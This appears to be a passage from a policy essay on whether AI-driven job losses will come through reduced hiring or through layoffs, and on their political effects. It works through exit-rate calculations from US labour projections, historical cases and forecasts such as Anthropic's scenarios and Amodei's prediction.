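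It is hard to predict from this evidence whether blocked careers would push people to the left or the right. The evidence does suggest that the effect on young people could outlast the hiring freeze by decades, whereas a bookkeeper laid off at 50 probably has more settled opinions. But the studies cover everyone who was young in a bad economy, including those who found good jobs. AI could block some careers while the rest of the economy does well, and nobody knows whether that would change beliefs as much as a recession does.

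### Educated young people and protest

The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, is the best-known case of unrest among educated young people without good jobs. Campante and Chor (2012), in *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, point out that schooling had expanded quickly across the region while job prospects stayed poor, especially in the countries with the largest uprisings. Using surveys from many countries, they later found that educated people who earned less than their background would predict were more likely to protest.

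Grievance is one explanation. Campante and Chor also suggest a simpler one, that people with poor job prospects give up less by spending their time on politics. Either could apply to graduates whom AI keeps out of work. But most Arab countries in 2010 offered no realistic way to vote out a government, so people with the same complaint in a democracy may never need to protest in the streets.

Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, argues in *End Times* (2023) that societies become unstable when they produce more people who expect wealth and power than there are positions for them. He calls this "elite overproduction". Some of those who don't get a position become "counter-elites" and turn against the established order.

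In Turchin's theory, frustrated elites need followers to cause unrest, and they find them when ordinary people's living standards stagnate. A state weakened by debt or lost legitimacy is less able to resist them. In 2010 Turchin predicted that the United States and western Europe would become more unstable over the following decade, and many readers think he was right.

Turchin wrote mostly about too many people competing for elite positions, but AI could produce the same surplus by reducing the number of positions. Someone who trained as a lawyer because the profession seemed to lead to wealth or political office would be in much the same situation either way.

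Many historians doubt that ancient Rome, medieval France and modern America follow a common pattern, and object that turning patchy records into numbers makes the evidence look firmer than it is. The idea of a surplus elite is also hard to test. If a country with many unemployed graduates stays calm, a supporter can reply that the graduates weren't elite aspirants or that the state was still strong enough to prevent unrest. A single correct forecast of "instability" is weak evidence for the theory, especially if it was made just after a financial crisis, when many other theories would have predicted the same thing.

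The number of graduates alone is a poor predictor of unrest. The share of American adults with a degree rose about fivefold between 1940 and 2000, and for most of that time employers created enough professional jobs for the new graduates. Turchin's thesis is more plausible as a warning about what could happen if the number of professional jobs stopped growing and ordinary workers' pay also stagnated.

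### Is attrition quieter?

Workers laid off when a factory closes know each other and may already have a union, and a local newspaper can report the closure. Autor and colleagues think trade had such visible political effects because the damage fell on particular places and groups. They note that new technology has affected workers in rich cities as well as in factory towns.

A hiring freeze gives people much less to organise around than layoffs do. An applicant who receives forty rejections doesn't know which of those jobs AI affected, or who else would have been hired. Rejected applicants also have no closing date to protest against and no shared workplace to picket. London's dismissed newspaper workers picketed Wapping for more than a year, but the young people who would have become printers in New York hardly appear in the historical record. Evidence that disappointed people often abstain,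 and that people in insecure work mostly don't vote, also supports the view that attrition causes less unrest.

One objection to this view is that if many occupations shrank by attrition for ten years, the people shut out could greatly outnumber those whom employers would otherwise have dismissed. Many would have degrees, and educated people are generally more likely to vote and better able to organise. Universities could also give them some of the connection that laid-off workers have through a shared workplace, because a whole class of computer science students may discover together that nobody is hiring.

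Attrition could also cause discontent among workers who keep their jobs, which neither side of this argument usually considers. The routine workers Kurer studied turned to populist parties without losing their jobs, so incumbents in a slowly shrinking occupation may become a larger political force than the people who can no longer get into it. The incumbents are older and vote more, and the decline can go on for decades.

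Layoffs seem more likely than attrition to cause sudden, local unrest that people can trace to an employer. The political effects of attrition would be slower and easier to mistake for something else, such as general distrust of politicians. They wouldn't necessarily be smaller, but the direct evidence so far shows only modest changes in how disappointed people vote.

### Help for people who had jobs

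Laws that cushion unemployment are mostly designed for people who have lost a job. In the United States, workers can claim unemployment insurance if they lose a job through no fault of their own and earned enough in roughly the previous year. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. A new graduate with no recent earnings does not qualify.

US federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before they close a site or carry out a large layoff. Employees can use the time to look for work, and officials can send in advisers. The law doesn't require notice when a company cuts 500 posts by not replacing people who resign.

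Governments therefore learn much less about the people whom attrition harms.

Denmark lets new graduates claim unemployment benefits at a reduced rate if they join an insurance fund soon after finishing their course.

Benefits may weaken populist parties as well as reduce crime. Foster and Frieden examined 189 European elections between 1990 and 2017 and found that populist parties did worse in countries that spent more on social support, especially on income for unemployed people. Countries with generous benefits differ in many other ways, so the spending may not be the cause.

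Kurer suggests that traditional welfare may do little to reduce support for right-wing populism, because the people who support it aren't poor but worry about their position relative to others. Generous benefits might still reassure people who fear losing their jobs, even if most never claim them. They would do less for someone whose job is secure but whose occupation is no longer much respected.

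### Public opinion and the 2026 midterms

Nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the coming decades, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in Axios' *How California is preparing for AI workforce disruption*. The finding doesn't show whether they expect to be laid off or worry that their children won't be hired.

Job losses became a campaign issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties raised them, along with children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

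Voters may react more strongly if they start to lose work. Unemployment was still low at the election, so most people who worried about AI were worrying about the future. Kurer's research suggests that fear of decline can change how people vote on its own, but in his studies routine work had been declining for decades.

### Proposals for laid-off workers and for entrants

Some proposals mainly help people who lose jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to track AI's effect on employment and to look at safeguards such as retraining and severance pay. Severance pay does not help entrants who were never hired, but retraining could if they are allowed to enrol. Better data might at least show how many entrants are not being hired.

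Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) concentrates on financial support, which the company considers easier to provide than new jobs. The paper also says that money isn't sufficient and that society should keep looking for ways to maintain full employment. Anthropic sells the technology that may displace these workers, so it has an interest in how governments respond. Entrants could qualify for payments based on low income, but not for payments that replace lost wages.

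Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, started a research group at Georgetown University in January 2026 to develop policies for workers whom AI disrupts, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In a later essay, which Irwin and Brown describe, he argues that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose work. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He also argues that workers can hold out for better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff.

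Full employment would help laid-off workers and new workers, because both need job openings. When automation kept young women out of telephone work, for example, they fared worse where other employers weren't hiring.

In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, warns that unemployment could reach the level of the Great Depression and calls for a mass employment programme funded by taxes on AI. A programme on that scale would be hard to justify now, with unemployment at 4%. But it could take years to set up, which is a reason to plan it before the layoffs come.

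Public jobs would do more to support incomes than to relieve disappointment over careers. A computer science graduate who takes a government-funded job in a care home earns a wage and may come to like the work. But the graduate could still have fallen well short of expectations by Kurer and van Staalduinen's measure, and that shortfall was associated with abstention and radical voting among people with the same income.

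## What would turn attrition into layoffs

Employers in most of the earlier cases used both attrition and layoffs, but in very different proportions. The table compares the cases in which an occupation, industry or company shrank. It omits the general studies of mass layoffs and of people who graduated in recessions, which measure how lost work harms people.

| Case | Speed of decline | Main path | Did other jobs grow? | Who bore most of the loss |
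|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young Americans in AI-exposed jobs, 2022–26 | 11% at ages 22–25 in under four years | Reduced hiring | Yes, in less exposed occupations | Entrants |
| Klarna, 2023–24 | 22% in about a year | Attrition | Unknown | People it would have hired |
| Block, 2026 | 40% within months | Layoffs | Unknown | Incumbents |
| US factories facing Chinese imports, 2000–19 | Under 2% a year overall, but total at closed plants | Closures, then reduced hiring | Mostly after 2010, and mainly for graduates | Factory workers, then young people without degrees |
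| US telephone operators, 1920–40 | 50–80% of young operators at each cutover | Reduced hiring, some dismissals | In most cities | Existing operators, especially older ones |
| US routine jobs, to 2012 | A quarter of their share of the population over decades | Fewer people hired or rehired | Partly, often in low-paid services | Laid-off workers who couldn't return |
| Swedish occupations, 1985–2013 | Roughly 1% a year | Reduced hiring and job changes | Yes | The lowest paid |
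| German factories with robots, 1994–2014 | Under 1% a year | Reduced hiring, early retirement | Yes, in services | Machine operators |
| West Coast docks, 1960s | Slow, because cargo grew | Attrition with guaranteed pay | Unknown | Probably men without full registration |
| Washington Post printers, 1974–80 | About 11% a year | Attrition and buyouts | Unknown | Would-be printers |
| London newspapers, 1986 | Nine-tenths of jobs almost at once | Dismissals | Unknown | Existing workers |

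### Gentle and harsh declines

The average speed of a decline is a poor guide to how many people lost their jobs. American manufacturing shrank by less than 2% a year, only about twice as fast as the Swedish occupations, yet factory closures put many people out of work because individual employers lost more of their work at once. A furniture plant without customers, or a telephone exchange on the morning after its cutover, needed far fewer people than the day before, and attrition could not reduce the workforce that quickly.

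The outcome also depended on whether other employers wanted the people who were no longer needed. The telephone exchanges give the best evidence, because one company installed similar machines in hundreds of cities. Young women usually found other work, but not where the Depression had hit hardest. The evidence from Sweden and Germany is harder to interpret because declines there were slow and workers were well protected, and either the pace or the protection could explain why incumbents lost so little.

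A decline that is gentle for incumbents can still shut entrants out, as the New York printers' contract did.

### Exit rates in exposed occupations

An occupation can shrink without layoffs only as fast as people leave it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines an occupation's openings as its new jobs plus the people who leave it for good, so its published projections imply an exit rate:

exit rate = (openings per year − change in employment per year) ÷ average employment

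The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projects 289,500 openings a year between 2025 and 2035, while employment falls by about 14,200 a year. So about 303,700 people must leave each year, or 11.7% of an average workforce of 2.6 million. The table repeats the calculation for the Bureau's *Accountants and Auditors* (which covers 2024 to 2034), its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, and office support as a whole.

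| Occupation | Exit rate per year | Largest fall in four years without layoffs | Exit rate if a quarter fewer people left | Projected change in jobs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 11.7% | 39% | 8.8% | −0.5% |
| All office and administrative support | 9.6% | 33% | 7.2% | −0.4% |
| Accountants and auditors | 7.2% | 26% | 5.4% | +0.5% |
| Software developers and testers | 4.4% | 16% | 3.3% | +0.9% |

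These rates are approximate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes people who changed occupation after a layoff, which overstates the ceiling. But it counts a change of occupation only when someone moves between broad groups, such as from computing to management. It doesn't count a developer who becomes a database administrator, so the true exit rate from software development may be higher than 4.4%. This undercount matters less if AI is also reducing demand for database administrators.

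Software development has less room to shrink by attrition than most occupations, because developers who change jobs often stay in the field. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, found that 69% of people who switch jobs move to another occupational category. Only about half of accountants do, and software developers are also among the least likely to. A single technology company may have more room to shrink this way than the occupation as a whole, because its headcount falls even when the people who leave do the same work elsewhere.

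Moves out of an occupation depend on hiring elsewhere. An accountant can leave accounting by becoming a manager, but that move may no longer be possible if companies also want fewer managers. Attrition therefore can't shrink office work as a whole as fast as the exit rates for separate occupations suggest.

Recent declines have stayed well below these ceilings. Customer service lost about 130,000 jobs, 4.8% of its workforce, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. That is nearly as many jobs as the occupation is officially projected to lose in the whole decade after 2025. The 4.8% decline is less than half the exit rate, and by the earlier formula it would have cut hiring by about 41% without requiring any layoffs. Employment of general secretaries and assistants fell by 1.8%. Neither figure shows how much of the decline AI caused.

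### When people stop quitting

The official exit rates draw on ten years of data to smooth out booms and recessions, so they may be too high for a period in which few people quit. Americans quit 39.2 million jobs in 2024, 5.0 million (11%) fewer than the year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the monthly quits rate slipped to 2.1% in October 2026, while the hiring rate was 3.4% and the layoff rate was 1%.

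If exits from software development also fell by 11%, the ceiling would drop from 4.4% to 3.9%. This estimate is rough because many people who quit an employer stay in the same occupation, and retirements may not fall when quits do.

Widespread hiring freezes can further reduce how fast employment can fall without layoffs, because workers who have fewer places to go are less likely to leave. Suppose demand for accountants falls 6% a year. At the normal exit rate of 7.2%, employers still hire a few people. If a quarter fewer accountants leave, the exit rate is 5.4%, and employers must lay off roughly 9,000 people in the first year.

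Some signs suggest that this could ease. Irwin reports that job openings rose by 214,000 in October, taking the openings rate to its highest since May 2024. Finance and insurance added 162,000 openings and professional and business services added 108,000. Both sectors employ many people in AI-exposed occupations. More openings would give workers more jobs to move to, but the hiring rate hadn't risen yet, and one month's increase may not last.

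### AI agents and experienced workers

So far, employers have mostly hired fewer beginners. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also reduce demand for current employees.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. They were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on newer, harder tasks.

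Employers often give tasks of that length to experienced staff. But a model that fails half the time needs someone to catch its failures. METR's 27-hour figure also comes from tasks whose answers can be checked, whereas much of a senior developer's work is deciding what to build and persuading colleagues to agree. Time horizons are therefore a better measure of how fast the technology is improving than of how many developers a company could do without.

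If agents do reduce demand for experienced workers, a hiring freeze will be a poor response. A freeze reduces the number of beginners first, so a company that wanted fewer senior developers would lose the wrong people. The company could stop promoting juniors, but it would still have to wait for the seniors to leave, and people in mid-career are often years from retirement and reluctant to start again in another field.

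Experienced workers might lose pay instead of their jobs. Ahn and Carollo cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who find that automating the expert tasks in an occupation tends to lower wages but increase employment, while automating its simpler tasks does the opposite. If agents let less experienced people do senior work, employers may want to hire more of them at lower pay. That would help people entering the occupation and hurt those already in it, without any layoffs.

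### Recessions and new competitors

A recession would reduce both demand for workers and the rate at which they leave. Suppose AI alone reduces demand for software developers by 3% a year. If 4.4% leave each year, employers can manage through attrition. Then a recession cuts demand by another 4 percentage points, and a quarter fewer developers leave. Demand now falls by 7% in a year while only 3.3% of developers leave, so employers have to lay off 3.7%, or about 70,000 people. Layoffs happen only in the recession year, even though AI reduces demand by the same amount in both years. If employers don't rehire afterwards, the losses become permanent, as happened with routine jobs in the United States.

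New firms that use AI and employ few people could cause layoffs even in good times. For example, an accounting firm with 500 staff might lose 12% of them each year through attrition. If a new competitor takes a fifth of its clients and serves them with ten people, the older firm needs about 100 fewer staff. Attrition would take nearly two years to remove that many, but the firm loses those clients' fees immediately. It may have to lay people off even though national demand for accountants has barely changed. Chinese competition closed American factories in the same way, in an industry that was shrinking slowly overall. Established firms that expect such competition may also cut staff before it arrives.

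### The cost of dismissing people

American employers can usually dismiss workers without giving a reason, and federal law doesn't require severance pay. Dismissing workers costs more in much of Europe. These costs affect how long an employer will keep people it no longer needs.

Suppose a company has more staff than it wants and 8% of them leave each year. If the surplus is 4% of the workforce, attrition removes it in six months, and the average surplus post lasts three months. Waiting therefore costs three months' pay for each post. If severance also costs three months' pay, the employer has no reason to prefer a layoff. With a surplus of 16%, attrition takes two years and waiting costs a year's pay for each post, so layoffs are much cheaper. In general:

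cost of waiting, in years of pay per surplus post = surplus ÷ (2 × share of staff who leave each year)

A law requiring a year's severance would make attrition no more expensive than layoffs for staff surpluses of up to 16%. Weak dismissal law therefore matters most when demand falls somewhat faster than people leave. It makes little difference when demand falls slowly, because employers have no surplus. Strict law can't save jobs at a company that runs out of money. It may also make employers more cautious about hiring, which could make it harder for new workers to find jobs even as the law protects current employees.

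### What could keep the decline gradual

Cheaper services could attract enough new customers to prevent layoffs, but the growth needed varies greatly between occupations. If AI let each worker produce 15% more every year, avoiding layoffs would require demand to grow by about 10% a year for software, about 7% for accounting, and only 1.5% for customer service. Customer service needs so little growth because so many workers leave it anyway.

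Software may well grow that fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers and testers to rise 10% by 2035, partly because companies need more AI and security software. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the electronic spreadsheet, which replaced clerks who did calculations by hand but didn't replace accountants. This supports the idea that demand for an occupation can survive automation of its routine work. But demand for the clerks didn't survive, and spreadsheets couldn't do an accountant's other tasks.

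Slow adoption would also help keep attrition from turning into layoffs. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, points out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that capable AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Companies have to reorganise work before they can do without people. Ahn and Carollo cite a Census Bureau survey in which more firms use AI to assist with tasks than to automate them fully.

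Employers also seem to be giving exposed workers different work. Ahn and Carollo found that, since language models arrived, workers in highly exposed occupations have become more likely than others to change duties within the same job. This is better evidence of adaptation than a survey of employers' plans, though it doesn't show whether the new duties will last.

Retraining can prevent layoffs by raising the exit rate. A customer service representative who qualifies as a nurse leaves voluntarily, and the employer can close the post. But Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven of the workers who need to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification, and people who don't have time to get one will stay in their jobs until their employer lays them off.

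### Forecasts that imply attrition

Two prominent forecasts show the United States gaining jobs over the next decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts 5.9 million more jobs in 2035 than in 2025, a rise of 3.5%. Office and administrative support is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other occupational group, but only 4% of its total over ten years. The Bureau still expects about 1.7 million openings a year in this work. Attrition could easily absorb a decline that slow.

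The projection is weak evidence against mass layoffs, however, because it assumes full employment in 2035 and technological progress at its historical pace. The statisticians warn that their methods probably won't give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. *AI exposure and the future of work*, from the labour research organisation the Upjohn Institute, also concludes that many exposed professional occupations will grow while clerical ones shrink. But it combines AI exposure scores with an earlier set of the same official projections, so it isn't an independent forecast.

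Ramírez and colleagues, who model AI more directly, estimate that automation could remove work equivalent to 36 million American jobs by 2035, while economic growth and the AI industry create demand for more than 40 million. About 11 million workers in declining occupations may need to find a different kind of job. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate and how much that reduces demand for labour.

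Spread evenly over ten years, that would be 1.1 million people a year, or about 0.7% of employees. Roughly 1.8 million people already leave office and administrative support each year. So even the top of the forecast's range is compatible with almost no layoffs if the decline is gradual and employers share it fairly evenly, but it could still involve many if they don't. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, where workers have less money to live on while they retrain.

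Past forecasts of this kind give reason for caution. Anthropic notes that a prominent study classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but employment in most of them was still growing healthily ten years later. Official occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have been little better than extending past trends.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, describes three possible American economies in 2030. In the modest scenario, AI has about as much effect as the internet did. In the substantial one, AI can do half of all knowledge work, mostly on its own, but people still do most of that work without it. In the extreme one, AI is better than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, employers adopt it quickly, and it creates almost no new tasks for people.

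According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the substantial scenario reduces white-collar employment by about 4%, and the extreme scenario by over 20%. A 4% fall by 2030 is about 1% a year, below every exit rate in the table. Anthropic describes the workers whose jobs disappear as displaced, but employers could make a cut of that size by not replacing people who leave. Economists who reviewed Anthropic's model pointed out that it doesn't follow individual workers, so it can't distinguish layoffs from attrition.

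A fall of just over 20% averages between 5% and 6% a year. Software developers don't leave that fast, though accountants and customer service representatives do. The decline may also be much faster near the end. If white-collar employment fell by 1%, then 3%, 6% and 12% in successive years, the total would be about 21%, but the last year's fall would exceed the exit rate of every occupation in the table. Unemployment reaches nearly 12% in this scenario, so it almost certainly involves mass layoffs.

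Anthropic's model omits recessions and government responses. A recession would make layoffs more likely in any of its scenarios, while a government could use some of the extra growth to limit them. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated AI's effects.

### Amodei's prediction

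Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The predicted loss of entry-level jobs and the predicted rise in unemployment imply different paths of displacement.

Employers could eliminate half of entry-level jobs mostly through attrition, because people don't stay beginners for long. If juniors spend three years at that level and employers hire half as many each year, the number of juniors halves within three years without a layoff.

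Cutting entry-level hiring alone wouldn't raise unemployment to 10%. About 4 million Americans leave high school or college each year, and in the ADP payroll data, 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the occupations more exposed to AI. If employers closed half of the entry-level openings in those occupations, about 1.1 million people a year would miss out, or 5.7 million over five years. Even if none of them found other work, unemployment would rise by a little over 3 percentage points, from 4% to about 7%. It would reach 10% only if employers also laid off experienced workers or a slump put many other people out of work.

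Amodei's emphasis has since changed. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, quotes him arguing that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time. Each worker would then produce about ten times as much, so employment would stay level only if customers bought about ten times as much. Demand for software might grow that much, but demand for tax returns is very unlikely to.

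Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory had seen no significant effect of AI on the American labour market as of July, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among less exposed workers. This is evidence against the faster end of Amodei's range, but the five years don't end until 2030.
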